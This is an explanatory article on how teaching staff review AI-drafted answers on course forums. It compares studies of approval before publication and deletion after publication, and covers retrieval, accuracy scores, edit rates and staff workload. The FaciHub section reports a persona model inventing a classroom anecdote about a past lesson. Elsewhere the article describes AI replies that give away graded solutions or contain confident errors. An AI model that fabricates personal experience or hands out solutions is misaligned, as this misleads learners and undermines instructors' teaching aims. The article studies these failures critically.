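# Human oversight of AI answers in online course forums: facilitators, upvotes and accepted answers

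## Course forums, AI replies and the errors that have to be caught

A course forum is a message board where learners in a class post questions about lectures, exercises and deadlines, and other learners or the teaching staff answer in view of everyone enrolled. Many of these forums now also carry AI replies, which are answers written by a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it), whether or not a person has checked them. The models make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and a learner who had to ask is badly placed to notice them. Courses therefore rely on people to catch the errors. Staff review the replies, other learners vote on them, and the learner who asked can mark one as having answered the question. How useful these signals are depends first on how the replies are produced, what kinds of errors they can contain, and how often those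 errors occur.

### Threads, marks and workload

A thread consists of one learner's post, the responses to it, and comments on those responses. The learner who posts a question is the asker. Anyone responsible for the board is a facilitator, whether professor, teaching assistant, mentor or appointed moderator. A learner can also be a facilitator. On Open edX, the open-source platform behind many massive open online courses, a course can give enrolled learners the role of "Community TA". According to Open edX's *Best Practices for Moderating Course Discussions*, these learners can then edit posts, delete them and mark answers as correct, as staff moderators can.

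Readers see up to three kinds of mark on an answer. An endorsement shows that a facilitator considers the answer good. On the forum service Piazza, an instructor clicks "good answer" to add a green label to a learner's answer, according to Piazza's *How to Endorse a Student Question, Answer, or Followup*. Ed Discussion uses a blue ribbon. An upvote shows that a reader found the answer useful. Open edX's version is a "like", and Ed's is a heart, which signifies agreement and does not reveal who gave it, according to the University of Pennsylvania's guide for students. Learners can often sort posts by upvotes, so posts with many votes are more likely to get readers and responses, according to edX's *Running Course Discussions*. An accepted answer is the one the asker has marked as resolving the question.

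Real platforms blur these categories. In edX's older guide, a single check mark both endorses a response and marks it as the answer. According to Open edX's *Providing Feedback on Contributions*, learners can mark an answer as correct only on their own questions, while moderators can do so on anyone's. Anyone who uses check marks as evidence of quality therefore has to find out who added them.

Large courses generate more questions than their staff can comfortably handle. Open edX estimates that a big forum takes a moderator five or more hours a week, and longer near deadlines. *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes an online master's course in which about 300 students posted roughly 10,000 messages each time it ran. Professor Ashok Goel had eight teaching assistants, so there were over 1,100 messages for each of the nine staff. Much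 of the traffic is repetitive. *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang and Singh, 2025) describes students who struggle to find an existing answer and ask again, while staff deal with the same concerns repeatedly and everyone else waits longer.

The whole class can read a forum answer long after it is posted, whereas a private chat with an AI tutor reaches only the learner who opened it. This visible, lasting record is one of the strengths that forums keep, according to *Asynchronous discussion forums in the age of AI tutors*, a July 2026 review of the evidence. But a wrong answer left on the forum can mislead people who never asked the question.

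### How a question becomes an AI reply

Automated answers on course forums are older than large language models. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) recounts that in 2016 Goel's group put a program named Jill Watson on its course's Piazza forum to handle routine, frequently asked questions. It ran on IBM's Watson platform and, according to Goel's *The Return of Jill Watson*, answered from class syllabi. For most of April it posted directly to students, who did not yet know it was a program, but only when it was 97 percent confident in its answer. Gizmodo noted that being certain is not the same as being correct, and a confidence threshold lets through the errors that the program is confident about. Later versions use ChatGPT, and by 2024 Jill Watson had become a private assistant inside the learning platform, according to *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*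 (2024).

Current systems write a new reply to each question. An early example is RetLLM-E, which Mitra, Miroyan and colleagues (2024) developed at the University of California, Berkeley for forums such as Piazza and Ed. The process has five steps, and each can introduce its own errors.

First, a person or a program decides whether the model should see the question at all. *EduMod-LLM* (Mittal, Khare and colleagues, 2025), from the same Berkeley group, describes a data science course there with about 1,200 students and 59 staff. Students could opt in to AI help when they posted, and teaching assistants then triggered the system for questions they thought suitable. Other courses let the system respond to every new post. Software may also have to convert a screenshot of code into text before going further, which is another point where a character can be lost.

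The next step is retrieval, in which the system looks up course material and gives it to the model with the question. A general-purpose model needs this material because its training covers plenty of calculus but not the deadline for this year's fourth problem set. RetLLM-E runs two searches, one through past questions that instructors have answered and one through course documents. A common search method, which Wang and Singh use, converts each stored passage and the new question into lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent their meaning, then fetches the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

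The search often misses relevant passages. Mittal and colleagues tested several methods on 111 questions about assignments, for which people had identified the relevant passages by hand. A standard search that combined embeddings with keywords ranked 46 percent of the relevant passages first and 72 percent in the top five. Their own method, which summarises each document by its chapters and problems and works down through the summaries, reached 78 and 95 percent. When a search finds nothing useful, the model must still write an answer. Wang and Singh list this as a weakness of RetLLM-E, which may produce a wrong response without related documents.

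In the third step the system assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives, from the learner's question, the retrieved passages and standing instructions from the course. The Berkeley prompt casts the model as a teaching assistant and calls for concise answers based mainly on the supplied excerpts. If the context makes the question hard to answer, the model is instructed to apologise, say that it does not know, and ask the learner to wait for staff. Many instructions concern teaching more than facts. A sample prompt in Caltech's December 2025 guide to Bots++, Ed's built-in AI feature, has the model ask a clarifying question first and, instead of solving a numerical problem, ask which strategies the learner has already tried. Such instructions are important because the material that the Berkeley system retrieves for an assignment can include the official solution, and only a line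 or two of the prompt is there to keep it out of the reply.

The model then generates the reply a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Nothing in this process checks the finished text against the facts. Some systems add a second model that criticises the draft and sends it back for another attempt. Mittal and colleagues tried that with GPT-4o, and the average factuality score was 4.508 out of 5, the same as for the basic version without a critic.

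Last, the system either keeps the reply as a private draft until a facilitator approves it (review before publication) or posts it at once. Posting at once allows at most review after publication, in which a facilitator may endorse, amend or delete the reply, as happens in a calculus course in Lausanne and with Harvard's CS50 Duck. Bots++ offers both settings. It can leave a comment that only staff see, for them to review and post, or answer learners directly, preceded by a disclaimer if the course wants one. Caltech recommends the staff-only setting, especially to first-time users.

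### Four kinds of quality

A reply can be good in one respect and bad in another. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, had calculus instructors grade replies separately for correctness, completeness, relevance and alignment with what the student wanted.

A reply is correct if its statements are true, although in the calculus study a reply with a small arithmetic slip could still earn the top grade if it had no conceptual error. A reply is complete if it includes everything the learner needs, and relevant if it sticks to the question. The instructors' relevance scale ran from clear and focused, through verbose but still on topic, to misleading. One student in that course asked whether it was possible to study the limit of an inverted ratio. The instructor replied in one sentence that it was, but that it changed nothing. The model also began with yes,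 but added several paragraphs about edge cases.

Teaching fit is whether an answer suits what the learner asked for and needs. To grade it approximately, the instructors first decided what kind of help the student wanted (an explanation, a hint, a check of their own work, a full solution and so on) and then whether the reply provided it. This method measures how well a reply matches the student's request better than how well it meets their needs. A student may ask for a complete solution to graded homework, and a reply that supplies one matches the request but defeats the purpose of the exercise. Human moderators have the same problem. Open edX warns them against posting spoilers and advises that a good guiding question can be better than an answer.

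In an invented example, a learner in a beginners' Python course writes: "My program should count the vowels in a word, but it prints 1 for *banana* and 0 for *robot*. This is for Friday's graded exercise. Could I have a hint about where to look?" Her code follows.

```
for letter in word:
    count = 0
    if letter in "aeiou":
        count = count + 1
print(count)
```

Suppose the AI explains that the second line resets the counter at every letter, so the program only registers whether the last letter is a vowel, and then gives the corrected program in full. The reply is accurate, complete and relevant to her problem. But she asked for a hint and got the full solution, which every classmate who opens the thread before Friday will also see. A reply with better teaching fit would have suggested that she print the counter's value at the start of each pass and see what happens.

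Anyone with a computer can confirm in a minute that the corrected program works. Judging whether the reply is good teaching takes other knowledge, such as whether the exercise counts towards a grade and how much help the course allows. This judgment also seems to take up a good deal of the human effort. *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback* (Miroyan, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that when teaching assistants at Berkeley edited AI drafts, most of their edits were deletions to improve the teaching style, and fewer dealt with factual errors or irrelevance.

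### How good unreviewed replies are now

Some published scores are close to perfect. Mittal and colleagues ran their system on 1,000 real forum questions, and the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 4.65 out of 5 for factuality, 4.96 out of 5 for relevance and 2.999 out of 3 for style, which included not giving away solutions. There are reasons to discount these scores. The grader was itself a language model, prompted to be kind and to choose the higher score when torn between two. The reference answers came from a workflow in which teaching assistants edited AI drafts, which probably favours replies that resemble such drafts. The style score is the least believable of the three, because the group's earlier system got 2.997 on the same scale even though assistants had trimmed its drafts mainly for style.

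*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) reports a tougher and more informative test. It uses questions from Dodona, a platform for learning to program where students can attach questions to the code they have submitted. Students in one introductory Python course asked 1,140 questions this way, in Dutch or English, over a semester in 2023–2024. The researchers drew 200 at random and removed 30 that contained personal information, lacked context or had nothing to do with programming. Course staff had answered 134 of the remaining 170 at the time. Students had solved the other 36 themselves or marked them as no longer relevant.

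An expert then wrote a reference answer to all 170, without revealing full solutions, and tested any advice that concerned a student's own code. Each competing answer, human or AI, received a score from 0 to 5 for how well it covered the same teaching points. A 5 means complete agreement with the reference, and a 3 is the lowest score at which an answer is acceptable to show to a student. A language model also did this scoring, and the researchers checked it against an expert on 100 separate answers. It gave the same score as the expert 55 percent of the time and came within one point about 92 percent of the time.

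The staff's own answers averaged 2.92. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged 3.335, and only GPT-5 mini failed to beat the staff among the recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the final comparison. Age and size mattered a good deal. Gemma 27B, a 2024 model that a university can run on its own machines, averaged 1.82. Gemini 3 Flash cost about half a US cent per question, so using it to answer the whole semester's questions would have cost $5.67.

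| Answers | Average score | Scored 3 or higher | Scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course staff (134 answers) | 2.92 | 65% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (170 answers) | 3.335 | 82% | 52% |

(The average for Gemini 3 Flash comes from a run in which the model could reason at greater length before answering than it could in the run behind the percentages.)

This comparison is with busy people rather than with the best that people can do. In the example Van Mullem and colleagues print, a student asked for help at 23:38 and a member of staff answered at 23:41, identifying the bug in a few sentences. The student thanked them four minutes later. Short answers lose points on a scale that rewards coverage, even when they are all the student needed.

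The scale also counts some sound advice as a fault when the reference answer leaves it out, as the same example shows. The student had converted angles to radians without storing the results. One AI answer explained this correctly, then added that the final distance should be rounded, not cut off at the decimal point. Both the scoring model and the human expert took off a point for the extra remark, although the assignment asks for rounding and the student's program cuts the number off.

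Of Gemini 3 Flash's 170 answers, 30 scored too low to be shown to a student. Some of these may have been accurate, since a reply can score 2 for padding or for missing two key points. Van Mullem and colleagues list the remaining faults as excessive detail, inaccurate information, invented claims and solutions given away. Stricter instructions do not easily stop the models from giving away solutions. Phrases such as "do not" and "never use" tended to confuse the models or draw them towards what they were meant to avoid, and the researchers got better results by describing what a good answer does. For the live version of the tool, they chose to have an educator check and edit each draft before publication.

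These findings come from one Python course and rely on one expert's judgment of the right answer. The three companies have since released stronger models, so current drafts would probably score somewhat higher, though the gains from bigger models were already shrinking near the top of the range.

Averages also don't show how a model responds when it can't answer a question. The Berkeley prompt tells the model to say so when the context makes a question hard to answer, but that instruction helps only if the model follows it instead of guessing.

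Suppose a course forum receives 100 questions that a model cannot answer correctly because the search found nothing or the syllabus doesn't cover them. A model that guessed at half of them would post 50 wrong answers, while one that guessed at only 5 would post 5 and leave the other 95 learners waiting for staff. Reviewers in two courses with the same forum software and prompt but different models could therefore have very different numbers of errors to catch.

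### The states an AI reply can pass through

From the moment a question appears, an AI reply to it can be in any of these states:

1. **Not generated.** The filter or a facilitator has kept the question away from the model, and the asker waits for a person.
2. **Private draft.** The reply exists, but only facilitators can see it. One of them approves it, edits it first, or throws it away. If nobody opens it, it stays here.
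3. **Published, with no human mark.** Learners can read the reply and act on it. Under review before publication a facilitator has already approved it by this point. Otherwise it may be that nobody on the staff has seen it.
4. **Endorsed, amended or deleted.** A facilitator has looked at the published reply and done something about it.
5. **Upvoted.** Other learners have marked it as useful, and it may have moved up the page as a result.
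6. **Accepted.** The asker has marked it as resolving the question, and the thread now looks settled to anyone who scans the list.
7. **Archived.** The course is over but the thread remains, and a system that searches past questions may retrieve the reply as source material for a new one.

Few replies pass through all seven, and the fourth, fifth and sixth can come in any order. An asker may accept a reply within minutes, hours before a facilitator opens the thread and finds it wrong. A facilitator may also read a published reply, find nothing wrong and move on without clicking anything, which leaves the reply looking the same on the page as one that no staff member has read.

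## Facilitators who approve drafts before learners see them

The safest way to run an AI tutor on a course forum is to hold each answer until a teacher or teaching assistant has verified or edited it, according to *AI tutors to help answer questions in your course*, a guide for teachers from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. EPFL also notes that learners then no longer get an immediate response. Review before publication works a little differently on each platform, which affects how much checking a draft gets.

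### From private draft to published reply

*Forum AI* (2025), a plugin for the open-source learning platform Moodle, has an optional setting that requires teachers to approve an AI response before it appears. When someone starts a discussion, the software notifies the teachers, who can open a page with the learner's post and the drafted response. They can edit the draft, save it for later, approve it or reject it. Pending drafts stay in a list. A history page keeps every approved and rejected response with its date and thread, so teachers can count the rejected drafts.

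Facilitators reviewing a draft see the question and the proposed answer, but not necessarily the evidence for it. If the draft gives a deadline, they have to check it from memory or look it up. EPFL's chatbot links to its sources where it can, which makes this check quicker.

Some tools also let the reviewer request a new draft. In *BoilerTAI*, Sinha, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe one they built at Purdue University. It checks Ed Discussion periodically for unanswered questions, has GPT-4 draft a reply to each, and puts the drafts on a dashboard for a teaching assistant. The assistant can approve a draft, edit it by hand, or request another version with or without code, in more or less detail, or following a custom instruction. The assistant has to read all of the new version, because regenerating a reply can also change the parts that were right.

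If no version is good enough, the facilitator can reject the draft and write an answer from scratch. Rejecting a draft without writing a replacement keeps a bad reply off the forum but leaves the learner with no reply.

Learners often see no sign that AI drafted an answer and a facilitator approved it. BoilerTAI posts the approved text as if the teaching assistant had written it. Udemy, a large marketplace for online courses, labels answers that began as AI drafts, but only instructors can see the label, according to Udemy's *Instructor Q&A Dashboard*. Learners on either platform cannot tell whether the facilitator rewrote the draft or approved it after a glance.

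### What the edits reveal

Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025), in *Oversight in Action*, recorded how one instructor at the University of Auckland worked with drafts in a second-year course on object-oriented programming. Their tool, AIDA (short for AI Discussion Assistant), ran on Ed Discussion and used GPT-4. It produced a draft only when the instructor asked for one, by typing a command as a comment on the student's post. The software then hid the command from students. There were five commands:

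- `#help` searches the course material and earlier forum posts, including the previous year's, and lists the five closest matches of each kind.
- `#reply` produces the draft. It is the only command that a draft requires, and the instructor can add instructions in plain English.
- `#prev` gives the model the earlier forum posts that the instructor has picked from the list.
- `#related` does the same for course material and assignment handouts.
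- `#anon` publishes the reply under a student pseudonym instead of the instructor's name.

When a student asked about the release of a lecture recording, the instructor ran `#help`, picked three earlier posts and got a short draft that needed no changes. When another student got stuck setting up Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the instructor skipped the search and told the model to write for a newcomer, distinguish Git from the website GitHub, and start with the likely cause of the problem.

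The data cover the first six weeks of the course, when 105 of its 307 students posted. There were 253 posts, excluding those that students deleted, and the instructor used AIDA to answer 95 of them. Qiao and colleagues used text-comparison software to compare each draft with its published version. Over half the drafts had fewer than ten additions and deletions combined, and some had none. Most of the edits were deletions, as at Berkeley. For instance, when a student asked about one detail of an assignment, the model wrote a long reply with a code example, and the instructor cut the code because the student only wanted the requirement clarified.

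A low edit count is weak evidence that a draft was right. In the Git draft's list of commands, the instructor changed `git push origin main` to `git push -u origin main`. The edit is small, but `-u` makes Git save the destination for the code, and the student's original problem was an error caused by having no destination set.

The counts also leave out some of the instructor's work. In an interview, the instructor said they often deleted a first draft and tried again with fuller instructions, but the 95 include only drafts they eventually adopted. On the other hand, some of the heaviest edits had nothing to do with quality. When a student replied to one of the pseudonymous answers, the instructor sometimes generated a draft just to be able to comment under the same pseudonym, then replaced the text with a sentence of their own.

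Nobody independently checked whether the published answers were correct. This matters because the instructor also used AIDA, instead of searching the web, for questions they could not answer themselves. An unedited draft may therefore mean only that the instructor saw nothing wrong with it. The instructor also requested drafts only for the 95 posts where they thought one was worthwhile. The other 158 include an unknown number that AIDA would have answered badly, and some that needed only a line or two, which the instructor sometimes found quicker to type themselves.

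The assistants who used BoilerTAI seem to have edited more heavily. Sinha and colleagues ran a trial in spring 2024 in four first- and second-year computer science courses with about 200 students each. For three and a half months, one teaching assistant per course answered forum questions only through BoilerTAI, without the students or the other assistants knowing. At the end, the four assistants reported how often they had to correct or significantly alter a draft. One answered "sometimes", two "about half the time" and one "most of the time".

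These answers come from four people's memories, so they are hard to compare with a count of edits. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, because the Auckland instructor could answer awkward questions without AIDA, while the Purdue assistants had to use their tool for every question they answered. If so, courses that draft replies to every question are likely to need more corrections than the Auckland figures suggest.

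### Written criteria for approval

A Chinese project developed a written standard, something neither the Auckland instructor nor the Purdue assistants appear to have used. In *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation*, Xiao (2026) tested a tool called FaciHub in a free-form open course on teaching with AI, which ran from 24 November to 29 December 2025. The course had 606 learners, over three-quarters of them working teachers. In a connectivist course like this one (the "c" in cMOOC), participants produce much of the content through discussion, and facilitators deliberately stay in the background. Most of FaciHub's drafts therefore contributed to a conversation rather than answering a question.

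Once a day, FaciHub chose where to contribute. It built a network of learners, posts and comments from the previous two days of activity. A single link in this network could join everyone and everything involved in one action, such as a comment, its author, the post above it and that post's author. FaciHub then ranked posts and comments by closeness centrality, which measures how few steps separate an item from everything else in the network. The top 5 percent became candidates for a reply, as did any reply a learner made to one of the AI's comments.

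This method favours busy discussions, where more people will read the reply. It would work poorly in an ordinary help forum, where the question most in need of a reply may be one nobody has answered. BoilerTAI instead searches for unanswered posts.

For each candidate, the model (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot) picked one of four roles. As a Guide, it responded to short or general posts with open questions. As an Amplifier, it praised detailed accounts of classroom practice and encouraged others to build on them. As an Empathizer, it was meant to reassure worried learners, and as a Critical Inquirer, to question extreme or one-sided views. Of the 625 drafts in the first two weeks, 440 were Guide replies and 178 were Amplifier replies. The other seven used the remaining two roles, which Xiao dropped from the third week onward.

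Facilitators then saw each draft with the post, the surrounding thread and the assigned role, and approved or rejected it. They judged it on three criteria, whose details they worked out with the researchers during those first two weeks:

| Criterion | Grounds for approval | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Role and task | Fits the assigned role and teacher identity, in a professional tone between peers | Unrelated identity, wrong tone, too many emoji, or off the course's theme |
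| Interaction | Clearly takes up the ideas in the comment it responds to | Ignores the comment, reads like a template, addresses the wrong person or credits them with someone else's experience |
| Factual plausibility and context | Invents no personal details or teaching experience, and presents examples as hypothetical | Made-up facts, experiences or institutional details, or a clash with the comment or the course |

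The first and third criteria are in tension. FaciHub's instructions gave the model the persona of Li Rui, a college English teacher who uses AI to grade essays and has joined the course with a problem to solve. A reviewer therefore had to approve replies that sounded like this invented teacher but reject those in which the teacher remembered a class. One of Xiao's sample Amplifier replies tells a made-up story about a writing lesson "last semester" in which a quiet girl objected to an AI essay because it left out the guilt she had felt when her grandmother was ill. The third criterion plainly rules out this reply, but Xiao presents it as representative of the Amplifier role and does not say whether reviewers approved it.

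Plausibility is also a weaker standard than correctness. It may be enough when teachers are swapping experiences, but a reviewer on a programming forum would also need to check, at a minimum, whether the suggested fix works and whether the reply gives away a graded solution.

In the first two weeks facilitators approved 446 of 625 drafts, or 71.4 percent. In the last three weeks they approved 500 of 642, or 77.9 percent. The approval rate was 46.9 percent on the first day and then ranged between 65 and 88 percent for the rest of the first two weeks. Xiao attributes the improvement to changes in both the prompts and the criteria. When reviewers complained about emoji or stock openings, for example, the researchers rewrote the instructions to the model. That should have improved the drafts, but the criteria were changing too, so the rise in approvals doesn't show by how much. Reviewers may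 also have become more lenient as they got used to the AI's style. Having people judge a set of first-day drafts again at the end, without knowing their date, would have helped separate these explanations.

Over the five weeks, reviewers kept 321 drafts, a quarter of the total, off the forum.

### Effects on discussion and on learners

Xiao also tested whether the approved replies improved the discussion. In weeks three to five, the software sorted the selected posts by time and assigned every other one to receive AI replies. This is a quasi-experiment because alternation is not random, although the two sets of posts were very similar in posting time and position in the network.

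Two coders and then a language model, GPT-5.2, classified what people wrote, using an established framework for studying online discussion. Social presence covers signs that participants come across as real people and feel part of a community, such as building on someone's point or addressing them by name. Cognitive presence covers the intellectual work of raising a problem, exploring ideas, and combining and applying them. The main analysis compared what each of 178 learners wrote in threads with the AI and in threads without it.

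Social presence rose from an average of 0.677 to 0.755 per contribution, where a sign scores one point if it is a main feature of the contribution and half a point if it is a minor one. Overall cognitive presence was slightly lower with the AI, averaging 0.764 against 0.810, a difference small enough to be chance. To check how often chance alone would produce such results, Xiao shuffled the labels 2,000 times within each learner's week. The overall rise in social presence was still significant, but open communication, one of the two components that had been significant, no longer was.

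The pattern was almost reversed in threads that learners started themselves. Learners showed no gain in social presence, but they raised more problems and more often applied ideas or produced something new. These subgroup results came from fewer learners and need repeating before anyone designs a course around them.

Learners who exchanged replies with the AI scored higher on social presence and on combining and applying ideas than those who only posted in the same threads, but even in this comparison their total score for cognitive presence was no higher. Xiao treats the higher scores as a sign that direct exchange matters more than the AI's mere presence. A simpler explanation is that people who answer comments are more engaged to begin with.

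The quasi-experiment compares reviewed AI replies with no AI replies. Measuring the effect of the review itself would also require threads where every AI draft is posted unreviewed, and few courses would agree to that after seeing the drafts that facilitators rejected.

There is much less evidence on how learners received BoilerTAI's replies. Sinha and colleagues report no significant difference in how students received AI-assisted and human answers, but this result rests on the impressions of the four assistants. Three somewhat agreed that students had responded positively, and the fourth was neutral. The researchers chose not to survey students because they didn't want knowledge of the AI to influence them. Students may well have liked the answers, but they believed a person had written them.

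### What approval secures, and the labour it takes

When facilitators must approve drafts, no AI reply reaches learners until a person has chosen to publish it. Coverage of published replies, as the term is used here, is therefore 100 percent, at least in the sense that someone has had each one on screen. Reviewers can still approve a wrong draft, but any mistake they catch is stopped before it misleads learners. A correction made after publication comes too late for learners who have already read the reply and moved on.

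The reviewer also has knowledge that the model lacks. Qiao and colleagues call it hidden context: what the instructor said aloud in a lecture, what a particular student needs, or a teaching aim that no document states. This knowledge matters most for judging whether an answer fits the teaching. Van Mullem and colleagues, who chose reviewed drafts for Dodona, add that students may lose trust in a university tool that gives them false information and switch to general-purpose chatbots that have no teaching restrictions.

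All this takes staff time, and drafts may not reduce the total. *AI-Powered Learning*, by the team behind Jill Watson, estimates that a teaching assistant needs 15 minutes to answer a question from the syllabus: one to read it, two to open the syllabus, ten to find the answer and two to type it. Nobody timed the search, and ten minutes seems long. If the proportions are roughly right, most of the possible saving is in the search. A reviewer who trusts the draft saves nearly all of that time, but one who checks it against the syllabus has to repeat much of the search unless the draft links to the right page. Much of the time saved can therefore come from skipping the checks that review is supposed to provide.

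One of the Purdue assistants said that before BoilerTAI they had to work out an answer, phrase it so that the student would understand, and make sure it was correct, whereas afterwards they mainly had to check that it was correct. Three of the four assistants somewhat agreed that they had become more efficient, and one somewhat disagreed. The Auckland instructor also reported saving time, particularly on questions whose answers were in the assignment handouts. Neither project published timings to confirm these reports.

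*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a related task, writing feedback on homework, with 11 teaching assistants in a machine learning course at Princeton in autumn 2025. After grading an answer, the assistants saw an AI draft of the feedback for a random half of the submissions, and could use, edit or ignore it. With drafts, the share of submissions that received feedback was 10.8 percentage points higher, and experts who compared matched pairs of comments usually preferred those from the group with drafts or had no preference. But the assistants spent about ten seconds longer per submission, and when they gave feedback, it took them no less time than without a draft. One assistant said that it took longer to proofread the draft and make sure the issue it identified was real.

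The assistants also used the drafts less as the semester went on, in 60 percent of their feedback on the first assignment but only 34 percent on the fourth. One stopped reading them towards the end, when the priority was to finish grading. Feedback in this course was optional, and the assistants spent part of the extra time on comments that nobody would otherwise have written. A forum question usually needs an answer anyway, so a draft is more likely to save time there. Still, the experiment is a reason to measure any time saved rather than assume it, and to expect staff to pay less attention to drafts when they are busiest. On a forum, that tends to be just before a deadline, when questions pile up.

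Careful reviewing may also take more mental effort than quick reviewing. The teaching assistants interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) wanted to form their own judgment of a student's essay before reading the AI's suggestions, and some worried that evaluating the suggestions would add to their mental load. A forum reviewer who works in this order has to think through the question before reading the draft answer. This is probably a better check than starting with the draft, but it loses much of the convenience of having one.

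### Whether learners can wait

Qiao and colleagues argue that forums are a natural place for approval because they are asynchronous. Learners there are used to getting answers from classmates or staff, and do not usually expect them at once. A forum answer can therefore arrive a few hours later without seeming unusual, whereas a chat tutor that had to wait for an instructor's approval would be almost useless. They also see some benefit in the wait, since help that is always available can tempt students to ask before thinking about the problem.

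The argument is reasonable, but the Auckland study does not test it and has no data on how long students waited or whether they minded. Learners who expect to wait may still mind waiting. Qiao and colleagues discuss an earlier assistant that gave immediate feedback on homework in a large programming course at Berkeley. After it was introduced, students finished their homework faster and posted noticeably less on the course forum. At least some of them seem to have been waiting for forum answers only because they had no quicker source of help.

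How much a delay matters depends on the kind of question. FaciHub drafted its replies once a day, but a comment on a colleague's lesson plan is about as useful a day later. For a student whose program crashes two hours before the deadline, a reply the next morning is too late. Some of the Dodona students whose questions staff never answered probably learned more by working the problem out alone, while others may just have run out of time.

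The software can add its own delay. Udemy's *New feature beta*, which announced AI drafts for instructors, said a draft could take up to six hours. Udemy's current help page says up to 12 hours, and Udemy offers drafts only in certain technical subjects, for questions of about 350 words or less with no image attached. An instructor who is online when a question comes in will often answer it before the draft is ready. Udemy also lets instructors post a notice saying when learners can expect a reply, a simple measure that would help on any forum with a review queue.

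Approval need not make answers slower than on an ordinary forum, where learners wait for a person anyway. A draft may even help the facilitator answer faster, but it doesn't shorten the wait before the facilitator starts work, which is usually most of the delay. If a learner posts at eleven on Saturday night and the staff return at nine on Monday morning, the learner waits about 34 hours whether the facilitator then needs fifteen minutes to write an answer or two minutes to approve one. Barghorn and colleagues similarly note that an immediate automated response is most valuable at weekends in their calculus course in Lausanne, because instructors are typically less available then.

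## AI replies published at once and checked afterwards

If a course publishes AI replies first and checks them later, a learner who posts on a Saturday night can have an answer within about a minute, but staff may not see it until Monday. Fast replies are most useful when staff are away, but errors also stay up longest then. Barghorn and colleagues studied a calculus course in Lausanne where students posted most near homework and quiz deadlines, and on Mondays, Wednesdays and weekends.

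### A small model trained on one instructor's answers

The course, Calculus I, had 610 students in autumn 2025. On its website, every paragraph of the lecture notes and every exercise has its own discussion space, so the software can identify the passage a question is about without searching for it. Before the course used AI, the instructor answered questions or verified answers that teaching assistants had drafted. In one three-week period before exams, students posted nearly 700 questions.

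The researchers collected 2,738 usable pairs of questions and answers from two semesters of these exchanges. They set aside 150 for testing and used the rest to fine-tune a version of DeepSeek R1, which means continuing its training on examples of the task it will perform. This version has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), small enough for a university to run on its own machines, so students' questions need not go to an outside company. According to the researchers, it costs about one fifty-sixth as much to run as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

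The instructor's answers were often short, because there were hundreds to write. To stop the model from learning to be equally brief, the researchers had a larger model write two longer versions of each answer, and checked 200 of these by hand. This step could change an answer considerably. In one printed example, a student asked whether the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem could help find the infimum and supremum (the tightest lower and upper bounds) of the sequence (−1)ⁿ + 1/n. The instructor explained that the theorem guarantees that something exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The longer version works out both bounds in full and makes the instructor's point only briefly, at the end.

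It also wrongly gives the first term of the sequence as −1 and calls this the minimum. The first term is 0, and no term reaches −1. Both bounds are still correct, so a student could easily miss the mistake. Training on long worked answers like this one probably contributed to the faults that the instructor later found in live replies.

### The 150-question test

Five calculus instructors, including the one who taught the course, graded the model's replies to the 150 test questions. They rated 75.3 percent fully correct, the figure Barghorn and colleagues report as the model's accuracy. They rated another 12 percent mostly correct and about 13 percent incorrect.

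The replies did less well in other respects. The graders judged 64 percent of them complete, a third clear and focused, and another 43 percent wordy but on topic. Only 44.7 percent fully matched the kind of help the student wanted. The model did best when students wanted an explanation, as they did in about half the questions. It did worse when they wanted a hint or a check of their own work, because it tended to give a long explanation anyway.

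The graders also compared each reply with the original answer from the course, and judged the AI reply worse in 64 percent of cases and at least as good in the rest. They knew which answer was which, and one of them had written or verified all the human answers, so the comparison may favour the humans somewhat. The graders explained that the instructor adjusted the answer to the student, sometimes giving just a quick confirmation or a pointed hint, which fits the other results despite the possible bias.

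When several graders assessed the same reply, they agreed on its correctness 92 percent of the time but on its relevance only 62 percent. Extra detail that one instructor considered helpful seemed like clutter to another. A different instructor running the live course might therefore have deleted different replies.

### What the instructor did with live replies

In the live course, the AI reply appeared almost immediately, marked as the model's, and students knew that the instructor would usually review it within 24 hours. By 25 November, 154 students had asked 569 questions, an average of 8.65 a day, with 27 on the busiest day. The instructor chose one of four actions for each reply:

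| Action | Share of replies | Approximate number | What learners then saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% | 150 | The reply, marked as approved |
| Added a comment | 27.6% | 157 | The reply and the instructor's comment |
| Edited and endorsed | 1.4% | 8 | The revised reply |
| Deleted | 44.7% | 254 | No AI reply |

(The numbers assume that the model replied to all 569 questions. The deletion rate matches the 44.7 percent in the earlier test only by coincidence.)

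The instructor thus deleted nearly half the live replies from a model that was fully correct three times out of four in testing. In interviews, the instructor said that the deleted replies were usually technically correct but too complex, or answered a different question from the one the student meant to ask, and that factual errors were a less common reason. The test results make this plausible. If 13 percent of the live replies were incorrect, as in the test, and the instructor deleted all of them, they would make up less than 30 percent of the deletions. The true share may have been higher, since many students posted photos of their notes, which another model had to turn into text first.

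A correct answer may still be worth deleting if it uses ideas the class hasn't met, because it can convince a student that they have understood less than they really have. On this website the reply appears beside the exercise, where everyone who gets stuck will read it.

The instructor in Lausanne rarely edited AI replies because editing often took more effort than adding a comment or writing a new answer. Editing meant going through every sentence, deciding what to keep and making the rest fit together, while a comment could just add a missing assumption or another line of reasoning. Facilitators with a private draft can cut the surplus before anyone sees it, as the staff in Auckland and Berkeley mostly did. A low editing rate therefore suggests good drafts when replies are reviewed before publication, but in Lausanne it mainly shows that the instructor had easier options.

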